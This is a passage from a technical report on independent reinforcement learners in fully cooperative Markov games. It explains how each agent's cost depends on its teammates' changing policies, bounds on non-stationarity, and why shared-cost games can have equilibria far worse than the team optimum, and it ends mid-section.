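# Independent learners in a shared-cost game: how each agent's objective depends on the others' policies, and where simultaneous learning leads

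## What a shared-cost game is and what an independent learner sees

A shared-cost game is a mathematical model of several decision makers, or agents, that act in one environment and all try to lower the same long-run cost. Control engineers use it for machines with many actuators and a single purpose, such as an array of valves that must move an object together. It is also a common model of full cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several programs learn by trial and error side by side. Control theorists call the model a "team". *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) uses the term "fully cooperative Markov game" and also lists "identical payoff stochastic game" and "multi-agent Markov decision process".

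An independent learner is an agent that learns only from the state of the environment, its own actions and the costs it incurs. It does not see the other agents' actions, even though those actions affect its costs.

The agents often have trouble finding the best joint behaviour, even though they have no conflict of interest. Each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others, who are changing theirs at the same time. The model is easiest to follow starting from the case of a single agent, where this difficulty does not arise.

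### One agent

A Markov decision problem describes one agent acting in discrete time steps. At each step the environment is in some state $x$, and the agent picks an action $u$ from a finite set. The agent incurs a stage cost $c(x,u)$, and the environment moves to a new state $x'$ with probability $P(x' \mid x,u)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The problem also includes a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which gives a cost incurred $t$ steps from now the weight $\beta^t$.

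A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, $u=\pi(x)$, while a randomised one assigns each action a probability. The long-run discounted cost of a policy, starting from state $x$, is the expected sum of all future stage costs with their weights:

$$J_x(\pi) = E^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\beta^t c(x_t,u_t)\,\Big|\,x_0=x\Big]$$

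An optimal policy makes this number as small as possible from every starting state. In a finite problem some deterministic policy always manages it.

Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a Mars rover returning to its base. Their example uses rewards, so larger is better. Reaching the base gives a reward of 10. The rover can drive straight down a steep slope, where it has an even chance of being wrecked, with a reward of −10. Or it can take a detour past two sites, with a reward of −1 for each site and some risk of getting stuck, which gives −3. The discount factor is 0.95, which can be read as a 0.05 probability that the battery fails after each move. The expected return is then 0 for the slope and about 4.1 for the detour, so the optimal policy takes the detour.

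A payoff is minus a cost. Control theorists tend to minimise costs and computer scientists to maximise payoffs (or "rewards"), but the two are mathematically equivalent. In costs, the rover's two routes come to 0 and −4.1, so the route with cost −4.1 is better. All definitions here are in costs. Games originally published in payoffs stay in payoffs and are marked as such.

### Learning from experience

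An agent that knows the cost function and the transition probabilities can compute an optimal policy. An agent that knows neither has to learn, and most of the learning rules for shared-cost games grow out of one single-agent method, Q-learning. It works with Q-values. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected long-run cost of taking that action now and acting optimally ever after:

$$Q^*(x,u) = c(x,u) + \beta \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u)\,\min_{v} Q^*(x',v)$$

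Once the agent has these numbers it needs no model of the environment. In each state it takes the action with the lowest Q-value.

Q-learning estimates them from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and the starting entries can be anything. After it has taken action $u$ in state $x$, paid the cost $c$ and arrived in $x'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,u) + \alpha\,\big[\,c + \beta \min_{v} Q(x',v)\,\big]$$

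The bracket is a new estimate, equal to the cost just incurred plus $\beta$ times the lowest current entry for the next state. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. Suppose the old entry is 4, the agent incurs a cost of 2, the lowest entry for the next state is 5, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new estimate is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, so the entry rises from 4 to 4.25.

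The agent must also keep trying actions that look bad, because its table may be wrong. A common method is to take a random action with some small probability and the best-looking action otherwise. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, restate the classical guarantee that the table converges to the true Q-values with probability one if the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. This guarantee requires that the costs and next states that follow a given state and action always come from the same probability distribution, which is no longer true when a second agent is also learning.

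### Several agents

A stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, puts $N$ agents in one environment with a common state $x$. Each agent $i$ has its own action set, cost function $c^i$ and discount factor $\beta^i$. All agents act simultaneously, and their choices form a joint action $\mathbf{u}=(u^1,\dots,u^N)$. Agent $i$ then incurs the cost $c^i(x,\mathbf{u})$, and the next state $x'$ occurs with probability $P(x' \mid x,\mathbf{u})$. As Arslan and Yüksel (2015) point out in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, the other agents therefore affect agent $i$ through both its current cost and the states that follow.

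A joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}=(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N)$ is a list with one policy for each agent. It is convenient to write it as $(\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i})$, where $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The long-run cost of agent $i$ is then a function of the whole list:

$$J^i_x(\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}) = E^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}(\beta^i)^t c^i(x_t,\mathbf{u}_t)\,\Big|\,x_0=x\Big]$$

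This is the same formula as for one agent, except that agent $i$ controls only one of its arguments. "Optimal policy" therefore has no meaning for agent $i$ until somebody specifies what the others are doing. The substitute is a best reply, a policy that minimises agent $i$'s cost against given policies of the others:

$$J^i_x(\pi^{*i},\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}) = \min_{\pi^i} J^i_x(\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}) \quad\text{for every state } x$$

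As long as the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision problem, so it has a deterministic best reply.

An equilibrium is a joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}^*$ in which every agent's policy is a best reply to the others' policies, so the equation above holds for every agent with $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{*-i}$ in place of $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}$. Arslan and Yüksel also use the control theory term "person-by-person optimal". No agent can do better by changing its policy alone, but two agents might do better by changing theirs together.

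The shared-cost game is the special case in which all the cost functions and all the discount factors are equal:

$$c^1=\dots=c^N=c, \qquad \beta^1=\dots=\beta^N=\beta$$

Every agent then has the same long-run cost $J_x(\boldsymbol{\pi})$, and it makes sense to ask for the joint policy that is best for all of them. A team-optimal policy is a joint policy with the lowest shared cost from every starting state:

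$$J_x(\boldsymbol{\pi}^*) = \min_{\boldsymbol{\pi}} J_x(\boldsymbol{\pi}) \quad\text{for every state } x$$

A deterministic optimal joint policy always exists. A single controller that picked the whole joint action would face a one-agent problem with a very long list of actions, and such a problem has a deterministic optimal policy. Because every agent sees the state, each could carry out its own part of that policy without communicating. The policy is also an equilibrium, since no joint policy has a lower cost. However, a team can also have equilibria that are worse than its optimum.

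The assumption that every agent sees the whole state makes an optimal solution much easier to compute in the worst case. For a finite problem, the worst-case time grows polynomially with the size of the problem under this assumption, but essentially doubly exponentially if each agent sees only its own part of the state (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

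### What the agents see

The imaginary central controller knows the costs and the transition probabilities. An independent learner has far less to go on. Before it acts at time $t+1$, its information is

$$I^i_{t+1} = I^i_t \cup \{x_{t+1},\, u^i_t,\, c^i(x_t,\mathbf{u}_t)\}, \qquad I^i_0=\{x_0\}$$

Each step adds the new state, the agent's own last action and the cost that followed to the agent's history. The agent sees the cost only as a number, without knowing the formula behind it, and it does not see the other agents' actions or policies. In Arslan and Yüksel's setting, the agent knows its own list of actions and its own discount factor, but it need not know that other agents exist. To the agent, the problem looks like a Markov decision problem with somewhat erratic costs, so the natural approach is to run Q-learning with a table $Q^i(x,u^i)$ that covers only its own actions.

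A joint-action learner, by contrast, sees every agent's action and keeps a Q-value for each combination of actions. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguishes the two by their experience, which pairs a payoff with the agent's own action for an independent learner and with the joint action for a joint-action learner. In a game with two agents and two actions each, an independent learner keeps two Q-values and a joint-action learner keeps four.

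A joint-action learner may know the value of all four combinations of actions, but it chooses only its own action, so it still has to guess the other agent's to decide what to do. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners make that guess by counting how often each of the other agents has used each action in the past, and they weight the joint values by those frequencies.

### Why designers accept the blindfold

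The simplest reason to use independent learners is that their tables are much smaller. Matignon and colleagues give the example of seven agents with six actions each. Each independent learner needs six Q-values per state, or 42 for the whole team. A joint-action learner needs one for every combination of actions, which is $6^7$, or 279,936 per state, and each of the seven agents would need such a table. With an eighth agent, the independent learners would need 48 Q-values per state in total, while each joint-action table would need about 1.7 million.

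In many applications, moreover, this information isn't available. A robot that relies on its own sensors would have to infer from them what its teammates are doing, and recognising actions is hard. Amato adds that some agents must learn while operating, without a simulator or any other central training phase that could pool their data. Even so, designers can often supply the state to every agent. Yongacoglu and colleagues mention a market price that all participants observe, and road networks in which a mobile application broadcasts the delay on each link.

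The main example in Matignon, Laurent and colleagues' *Designing decentralized controllers for distributed-air-jet MEMS-based micromanipulators by reinforcement learning* is a surface that moves small objects on jets of air. It has 96 tiny valves, and each can blow its jet in one of two opposite directions or stay closed, which leaves just enough air to keep the object afloat. An overhead camera tracks the object. A central controller would have to choose among $3^{96}$ combinations of valve settings at every step, a number with 46 digits. The designers rejected this design because of the processing load and the number of communication channels, and gave each jet its own controller instead. Every controller receives the camera's reading and the same payoff, but no information about what the other jets are doing.

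In a first test, ten controllers, each in charge of one column of jets, learned to hold a small cylinder at a target position. The state was the cylinder's present and previous position on a 41 by 41 grid. Each controller needed a table of 5,043 entries, whereas one central table would have needed more than 99 million. After 300 trials of plain Q-learning, the controllers could bring the cylinder to its target in about 0.2 seconds and keep it there to within a fraction of a millimetre. They learned in a simulation of the real device, and the simulation assumed that the jets did not disturb one another.

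Some working systems use many agents that are neither independent learners nor players of a shared-cost game in the strict sense. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...*, report on 67 controllers that have set speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville since March 2024. They too chose many agents over one because central control scales badly. But each controller has its own payoff and sees the limit that its nearest downstream neighbour has picked, and the policy came from joint training in a traffic simulator.

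### A two-by-two example

The smallest game that shows the difficulty has two agents, two actions and a single state, so the agents repeat the same round. It comes from Yongacoglu and colleagues, with both free parameters set to 1. Each entry is the stage cost that both agents incur.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | −1 |

If both agents play action 1, each incurs a cost of 1. If they play different actions, each incurs a cost of 2. If both play action 2, each incurs a cost of −1, which is a gain of 1.

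This is a coordination game because each agent does best by matching the other's action. If the other agent plays action 1, playing 1 gives a cost of 1 and playing 2 gives a cost of 2. If the other agent plays action 2, playing 2 gives a cost of −1 and playing 1 gives a cost of 2. The agents share these costs, so both prefer matching on action 2 to matching on action 1.

This is clear from the table, but an independent learner does not have the table. When agent 1 plays action 2, it sometimes incurs a cost of 2 and sometimes −1, and nothing it observes links the difference to a second agent. Its two Q-values can only average over the actions agent 2 happened to take.

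## How one agent's cost depends on the others' policies

In the two-by-two game, the average cost that agent 1 learns for action 2 depends on how often agent 2 plays action 2. The average is −0.7 if agent 2 plays it 90% of the time and 1.7 if agent 2 plays it 10% of the time. This dependence of one agent's long-run cost, and so of its best policy, on the other agents' policies is called coupling.

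It works through two channels: the stage cost $c(x,\mathbf{u})$ (the cost channel) and the transition probabilities $P(x' \mid x,\mathbf{u})$ (the transition channel).

### The induced decision problem

Suppose that every agent except agent $i$ keeps its policy fixed. In state $x$ the others then play the combination of actions $\mathbf{u}^{-i}$ with a fixed probability $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}(\mathbf{u}^{-i} \mid x)$, which is the product of their individual probabilities. Averaging the stage cost and the transition probabilities over these combinations removes the other agents from the formulas:

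$$\bar c^{\,i}(x,u^i) = \sum_{\mathbf{u}^{-i}} \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}(\mathbf{u}^{-i} \mid x)\; c(x,u^i,\mathbf{u}^{-i})$$

$$\bar P^{\,i}(x' \mid x,u^i) = \sum_{\mathbf{u}^{-i}} \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}(\mathbf{u}^{-i} \mid x)\; P(x' \mid x,u^i,\mathbf{u}^{-i})$$

These two functions define an ordinary Markov decision problem for agent $i$ alone, the induced decision problem. Its Q-values satisfy the same kind of equation as in the single-agent case, which Arslan and Yüksel write with the others' policies as a subscript:

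$$Q^i_{\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}}(x,u^i) = \bar c^{\,i}(x,u^i) + \beta \sum_{x'} \bar P^{\,i}(x' \mid x,u^i)\, \min_{v^i} Q^i_{\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}}(x',v^i)$$

An independent learner can't compute these averages, but it doesn't need to, because each cost and next state it observes is a random draw with the right average. Plain Q-learning therefore converges to these Q-values as long as the other agents keep their policies fixed.

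The construction requires the other agents' actions to depend only on the current state $x$. A learning teammate violates this condition because its next action also depends on its Q-table, which is not part of $x$. Agent $i$'s induced problem therefore changes whenever an update to that table changes the teammate's behaviour.

### Coupling through the stage cost

The two-by-two game has a single state, so only the cost channel operates. Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 plays action 2, and $q$ the probability that agent 2 does. Weighting the four entries of the cost table by their probabilities gives the expected cost per round:

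$$(1-p)(1-q)\cdot 1 + \big[p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big]\cdot 2 + pq\cdot(-1) = 1 + p + q - 4pq$$

Agent 1 controls only $p$. The slope of the cost in $p$ is $1-4q$, which is positive when $q$ is below 1/4 and negative when $q$ is above it. Agent 1 should therefore play action 2 only if agent 2 plays it more than a quarter of the time. (An agent that learns by gradient descent on this formula moves $p$ in the direction that the same slope gives.)

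Differentiating the slope with respect to $q$ gives −4. This mixed derivative measures the coupling between the agents. For every 0.1 that agent 2 adds to $q$, the cost of action 2 relative to action 1 falls by 0.4 for agent 1. In any game with two agents and two actions each, the mixed derivative is the sum of the two cost-table entries where the actions match minus the sum of the two where they differ, here $(1-1)-(2+2)=-4$. In a larger game, one can take the same difference for any two agents and any two actions of each.

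A small change in $q$ can reverse agent 1's best reply. At $q=0.2$, action 1 costs 1.2 on average and action 2 costs 1.4. At $q=0.3$, the averages are 1.3 and 1.1. Neither average changes by more than 0.3, but the best reply switches from always playing action 1 to always playing action 2. If agent 1 keeps playing action 1 at $q=0.3$, its average cost is only 0.2 per round higher than it could be. That gap grows to 3 if agent 2 moves to $q=1$, where action 1 costs 2 and action 2 costs −1.

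### Coupling through the next state

Agents can affect each other's costs through state transitions even when no stage cost depends on an action. For example, suppose two agents maintain a machine. Each agent incurs a stage cost of 0 when the machine is in a good state and 1 when it is in a bad state. In each step, each agent either works or doesn't, and working adds no cost. The next state is good only if both agents work. The discount factor is 0.9.

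Let $p$ and $q$ now be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 work in any given step. From the second step onwards the machine is bad with probability $1-pq$, so the long-run cost starting from the good state is

$$\sum_{t\ge 1} 0.9^t\,(1-pq) = 9\,(1-pq)$$

The slope of the long-run cost in $p$ is $-9q$, and the mixed derivative is −9. If agent 2 always works, agent 1 can lower the cost from 9 to 0 by always working too. If agent 2 never works, the cost is 9 whatever agent 1 does.

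In agent 1's induced problem, working in the good state has a Q-value of $9-9q$ and not working has a Q-value of $9-8.1q$. The immediate cost is 0 either way, so the difference of $0.9q$ comes entirely from the next state. An agent that compared only immediate costs would have no reason to prefer either action and no sign that another agent mattered.

This coupling gets stronger as the discount factor rises. The 9 in the formula is $\beta/(1-\beta)$, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the mixed derivative would be −99. If the agents repeat the two-by-two game forever, its long-run cost also grows with the discount factor, because the cost per round is multiplied by $1/(1-\beta)$.

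### What changes when the others learn

An environment is "stationary" if its probabilities are fixed, as Q-learning's guarantee requires. The game is stationary because $c$ and $P$ never change, but the induced problem is stationary only while the others' policies stay fixed. When those policies change from $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}$ to $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{-i}$, the averaged costs and transition probabilities change, which changes agent $i$'s Q-values and possibly its best reply. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, the agent's expected return can change even if its own policy and the game stay the same.

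*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes what is commonly called the "moving target problem" from the non-stationarity a single agent can face when its environment changes. A robot whose wheels wear down has to track a change that would happen under almost any policy. In a game, the change also depends on what the agent does. When agent 1 adjusts to agent 2, it changes agent 2's induced problem, and agent 2's adjustment then changes agent 1's.

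This can keep behaviour unsettled for a long time. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the entropy of a Q-learner's actions, a measure of how random they are, over a sliding window of 200 rounds. A single learner in a fixed one-state problem settles on one action, so its entropy would end up near zero. When the learner adapted alongside another, its entropy did not approach zero. The paper attributes this to the two learners disturbing each other, but cautions that an entropy curve is not a test of stationarity.

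### How large the change can be

If an agent's teammates change their policies only slightly, its cost should also change only slightly. The performance difference lemma makes this precise. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) credits the single-agent form to Kakade and Langford, and *Order Matters* (2023) states the lemma for joint policies.

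Let $Q^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(x,\mathbf{u})$ be the long-run cost of taking the joint action $\mathbf{u}$ once and following the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ afterwards. The advantage $A^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(x,\mathbf{u}) = Q^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(x,\mathbf{u}) - J_x(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ is the extra cost of that one departure from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. In costs, the lemma for a change from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ to $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ is

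$$J_{x_0}(\tilde{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) - J_{x_0}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = E^{\tilde{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\beta^t A^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(x_t,\mathbf{u}_t)\Big]$$

The proof uses a telescoping sum. On average, the advantage at step $t$ equals $c(x_t,\mathbf{u}_t) + \beta J_{x_{t+1}}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) - J_{x_t}(\boldsymbol{\pi})$. In the discounted sum, every $J$ term except the first cancels with one from a neighbouring step, leaving the total cost of the new policy minus $J_{x_0}(\boldsymbol{\pi})$.

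The machine example confirms the formula. If both agents always work, the long-run cost from the good state is 0. Now agent 2 switches to working with probability $q$ in each step. A single missed step has an advantage of 0.9, the discounted cost of one bad state. Agent 2 misses each step with probability $1-q$, and the discounted number of steps is 10, so the cost rises by $9(1-q)$, as before.

We can turn the lemma into a bound by measuring policy changes in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. If an agent that always played action 1 starts to play action 2 one time in ten, the total variation between its old and new policies is 0.1. $D_j$ is the largest total variation, over all states, between agent $j$'s old and new policies, and $C$ is the gap between the highest and lowest stage cost in the game.

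The advantages average to zero under the old policy. Their average under the new policy is therefore the difference between two averages of the same Q-values, one for each policy. Such a difference is at most the total variation between the two joint policies times the range of the Q-values, and that range is at most $C/(1-\beta)$. The agents randomise independently, so the total variation between the joint policies is at most the sum of the individual ones. Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, prove this last inequality with a norm that is twice the total variation. Adding up the discounted steps contributes another factor of $1/(1-\beta)$. If agent $i$ keeps its policy while the others change theirs, its long-run cost therefore changes by at most

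$$\big|J_x(\pi^i,\tilde{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{-i}) - J_x(\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i})\big| \;\le\; \frac{C}{(1-\beta)^2}\sum_{j\ne i} D_j$$

The sum has one term for each teammate. If each of the $N-1$ teammates changes its policy by at most $\delta$, the bound is $(N-1)\,\delta\, C/(1-\beta)^2$. Two long-run costs in the same game never differ by more than $C/(1-\beta)$, so the bound is informative only when $(N-1)\,\delta < 1-\beta$. With a discount factor of $\beta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one teammate can shift the cost by up to a tenth of its full range, and ten teammates could in principle shift it by the full range, as could a single teammate if $\beta = 0.99$.

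The cost channel contributes at most $C\sum_{j\ne i} D_j/(1-\beta)$ and the transition channel at most $\beta C\sum_{j\ne i} D_j/(1-\beta)^2$, which add up to the bound above. With a discount factor of 0.9, the transition channel accounts for 90 per cent of that bound. Its share is this large because a changed next state can affect all the costs that follow, while a changed stage cost affects only the stage where it occurs.

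The bound is much too pessimistic for the machine. If agent 2 goes from always working to missing one step in a hundred, the cost rises by 0.09, while the bound allows an increase of 1. The machine recovers as soon as both agents work again, so mistakes don't accumulate. If the bad state were permanent, the same lapse would raise the cost by about 0.83, close to the bound. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) derives a bound with the same two powers of $1/(1-\beta)$ for a single agent in a drifting environment, and constructs a case that meets it exactly.

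If the other agents change their policies and this changes the cost of each of agent $i$'s policies by at most $B$, then agent $i$'s old best reply costs at most $2B$ more than its new one.

### Measuring the shift during learning

The policy changes made during learning can be added up in more than one way. Erez and colleagues sum the changes from each episode to the next, which gives the path length of the others' policies. They show that in games with a fixed number of steps, this path length limits the total change in an agent's induced costs and transitions. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) instead sums the total variation distance between an opponent's policy in each episode and one fixed policy. That paper studies opponents, but the choice of measure also matters for teammates. A teammate that changes its policy once, halfway through learning, has a short path length,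 but its policy is far from any single fixed policy for many episodes.

A learner that gives all its past experience equal weight can have a large excess cost even when the path length is short. Erez and colleagues construct an example with one agent, $T$ episodes and a single change in the transitions. During the first third of the episodes, action $b$ is the better choice in a state that the agent never reaches. Afterwards the agent passes through that state in every episode, and $a$ is better. A learner that favours the action with the lowest total past cost needs another third of the episodes to outweigh its old evidence. Until then it plays $b$ at least half the time, so its excess cost is at least $T/6$.

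Sun and colleagues measured policy changes in StarCraft battles between a team of learning agents and a team controlled by the game. Their agents used a form of policy optimisation that clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities, which discourages large policy changes in a single update. When each agent had a clipping range of 0.1, the total variation between old and new policies, summed over the agents, grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Some ratios also exceeded 1.2, outside the clipping range. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially on maps with many agents. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend limiting each of the $N$ agents to $1/N$ of the total change that the team can tolerate.

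*LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar bound to filter advice. A language model writes instructions for agents that move through a road network, and the program sends instructions back for revision if they cause large drops in the other agents' payoffs or imply a large change of policy. The published bound measures policy change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. Its derivation omits a square root when converting from total variation to this divergence, so the published bound, unlike the total variation bound it starts from, can be too low for small changes.

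### When the coupling is weak

Coupling disappears from the two-by-two game if the cost of both agents playing action 2 is 3 instead of −1. The expected cost becomes $1+p+q$, the mixed derivative is zero, and agent 1 should play action 1 whatever agent 2 does. The cost is now additive, meaning it is a sum of one part for each agent. Agent 2 still adds 1 to agent 1's cost whenever it plays action 2, but it adds the same amount to both of agent 1's actions, so their ranking never changes.

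In a game with several states, additive stage costs are not enough to decouple the agents. The stage costs in the machine example don't depend on actions at all, yet the agents are strongly coupled through the next state. This coupling disappears if each agent has its own local state, which only its own actions affect. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) gives wireless communication, energy management and robot navigation as examples of such separate state chains. The players in its model have different payoffs, and any player's payoff can still depend arbitrarily on the behaviour of all the others, so the agents can remain coupled through their costs.

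Even so, researchers can prove much stronger bounds when the other agents don't affect an agent's state transitions. Erez and colleagues measure an agent's regret, the extra cost it accumulates compared with the best fixed rule for swapping its actions. If all agents run the paper's algorithm and know their exact Q-values, each agent's regret over $T$ episodes grows at most like $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. If each agent also has its own state chain, its regret grows at most like $\log T$, because the other agents' policy changes don't alter its transitions. Both results are upper bounds, so the actual regret in the two cases may differ by less.

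If the agents' state chains are separate and the cost is a sum of parts that each depend only on one agent's local state and action, the long-run cost is a sum of $N$ terms that each depend on one agent's policy, so the team's problem splits into $N$ unrelated problems.

Sparse interaction lies between this extreme and full coupling. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) assumes separate state chains and a team payoff that is a sum over small groups of agents, such as a penalty for each pair that collides. The long-run payoff then splits over the same groups, and each part depends only on the policies of that group's members. If two agents share no group, the payoff's mixed derivative with respect to their policies is zero, so each agent's policy still affects the team payoff the other receives but not the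 other's best reply. The split helps less when every agent can collide with every other, as in the paper's navigation experiments, where a team of ten has 45 pairs.

Real systems seldom meet these conditions exactly. *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (2025) proposes a measure of how strongly the agents' transitions depend on one another, and relates it to the error from approximating the joint value as a sum of one term per agent. Designers can estimate the measure from data to check whether this approximation is accurate enough for their system.

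### Three explanations for the same costs

An independent learner sees coupling only as variation in its costs and next states, and variation has other causes. Suppose agent 1 plays action 2 in the two-by-two game for 100 rounds. It incurs a cost of 2 in 20 rounds and a cost of −1 in the other 80, for an average of −0.4. At least three situations could produce these totals:

- **Random costs.** There is no second agent, and action 2 simply costs 2 with probability 0.2.
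- **Exploration.** Agent 2's policy is to play action 2, but in 40 per cent of rounds it picks an action at random, so it plays action 1 in 20 per cent of them.
- **A change of policy.** Agent 2 played action 1 for the first 20 rounds and has played action 2 ever since.

If the costs are random, agent 1 should expect action 2 to keep costing −0.4 on average. If agent 2 was exploring, the average will fall to −1 when it stops. If agent 2 has changed its policy, the cost is already −1 and the first 20 rounds no longer reflect it.

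Random costs and steady exploration by the teammate give each round's cost the same probabilities, so an agent can't tell them apart however much data it collects on action 2. Trying action 1 as well doesn't help, because random costs could also produce those results. A change in the teammate's policy does show in the data, because the high costs come first. But this pattern is much harder to see when the change is gradual and the teammate explores at the same time, and a change in the environment would look the same. Duan and colleagues attribute the biased estimates of agents in such systems to this difficulty in telling the effects of an agent's own actions from those of the others' changing policies.

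Yongacoglu and colleagues describe distributed Q-learning, in which an agent changes a Q-value only when the new estimate is an improvement. This in effect attributes every bad result to a teammate's exploration. The method finds the team optimum if costs and transitions are deterministic, but performs poorly if they are random, because bad results can then also come from chance. For instance, it would prefer an action that costs −1 one time in five and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.4, to an action that always costs 0.

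An agent could also watch its results for signs of a change. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a team of two, in which a speaker sees which landmark is the goal and a listener has to move there. After 20,000 episodes of training, they changed which landmark earned the payoff. A statistical test on the raw team payoffs detected the change in only one of three runs, more than 18,000 episodes late. Smoothing the payoffs first cut the average delay to 104 episodes but produced about 300 alarms before the change. Their method, which also tracks how much the smoothed payoffs vary, detected the change after 251 episodes on average, with about 11 alarms before it.

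These shifts were changes in the task, so the experiment did not test whether the method detects a change in a teammate's policy. Both agents were also learning throughout, so some early alarms may have been responses to real changes in their behaviour. Designers can avoid part of the problem by keeping all agents' policies fixed for long stretches, which rules out a teammate's change of policy as an explanation within each stretch.

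## Equilibria of a shared-cost game and their distance from the optimum

If the agents' policies stop changing because no agent can lower the cost by changing its own policy alone, the agents have reached an equilibrium. A shared-cost game always has an equilibrium in deterministic policies, but the agents may end up in one that has a much higher cost than the team optimum.

### Why a deterministic equilibrium exists

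The deterministic team-optimal policy that a central controller would find is an equilibrium. No joint policy has a lower shared cost, so no agent can reduce that cost by changing only its own policy.

A second proof does not use the optimum. The agents start from any deterministic joint policy, and one agent at a time switches to a deterministic best reply whenever that lowers its cost from some starting state. A best reply is at least as good as the old policy from every starting state, and all agents have the same cost, so each switch lowers the team's cost from some states and raises it from none. The agents can therefore never return to an earlier joint policy. A finite game has only finitely many deterministic joint policies, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

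Both proofs rely on the shared cost. Suppose instead that agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 when the two actions match and agent 2 incurs a cost of 1 when they differ. Whatever actions they choose, one of them can lower its cost by switching, so this game has no deterministic equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that stochastic games in general may lack one.

### How bad an equilibrium can be

An equilibrium need not be team-optimal. The two-by-two game shows this, here with the free parameter $a>0$ that the earlier table set to 1:

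| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | $a$ | $a+1$ |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | $a+1$ | $-a$ |

If both agents play action 1, either one would raise the cost from $a$ to $a+1$ by switching alone. Both playing action 1 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both playing action 2. If the agents repeat the game forever, the first equilibrium costs $a/(1-\beta)$ and the second $-a/(1-\beta)$, so the gap is

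$$\frac{2a}{1-\beta}$$

With $a=1$ and a discount factor of $\beta=0.9$, the long-run costs are 10 and −10, a gap of 20. The gap grows without limit as $a$ rises or as $\beta$ approaches 1, so no fixed bound on it holds for all games.

The gap between the worse equilibrium and the optimum is large relative to the range of costs in the game, a comparison that does not depend on the units of cost. The stage costs run from $-a$ to $a+1$, so the gap is $2a/(2a+1)$ of the range, which is two thirds for $a=1$ and 99 per cent for $a=50$. The agents stay at the worse equilibrium because of the miscoordination penalty, the extra cost they incur when they play parts of different equilibria. Measured from the worse equilibrium, that penalty is 1 per round for every $a$.

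The machine that runs well only if both agents work has an even worse equilibrium, in which neither agent ever works. Neither can lower the cost by changing its own policy alone. The equilibrium's long-run cost is 9, the highest that any joint policy can produce from the good state, compared with 0 if both agents always work.

A game can also have many bad equilibria. For example, agents might face the two-by-two table in each of ten states that follow one another at random, regardless of what the agents do. The agents can settle on either action 1 or action 2 in each state, and every combination of these choices is an equilibrium. The game therefore has 1,024 deterministic equilibria, only one of which is team-optimal.

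### The shape of the cost around an equilibrium

Many learning rules adjust policies in small steps, so the shape of the cost near an equilibrium matters. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) analyzes this shape for agents that adjust their action probabilities directly. The paper uses payoffs, but this report states its results in terms of costs.

Let $J(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ be the long-run cost averaged over a distribution of starting states. A joint policy is "first-order stationary" if no agent can find a direction in which a small change of its own probabilities lowers the cost:

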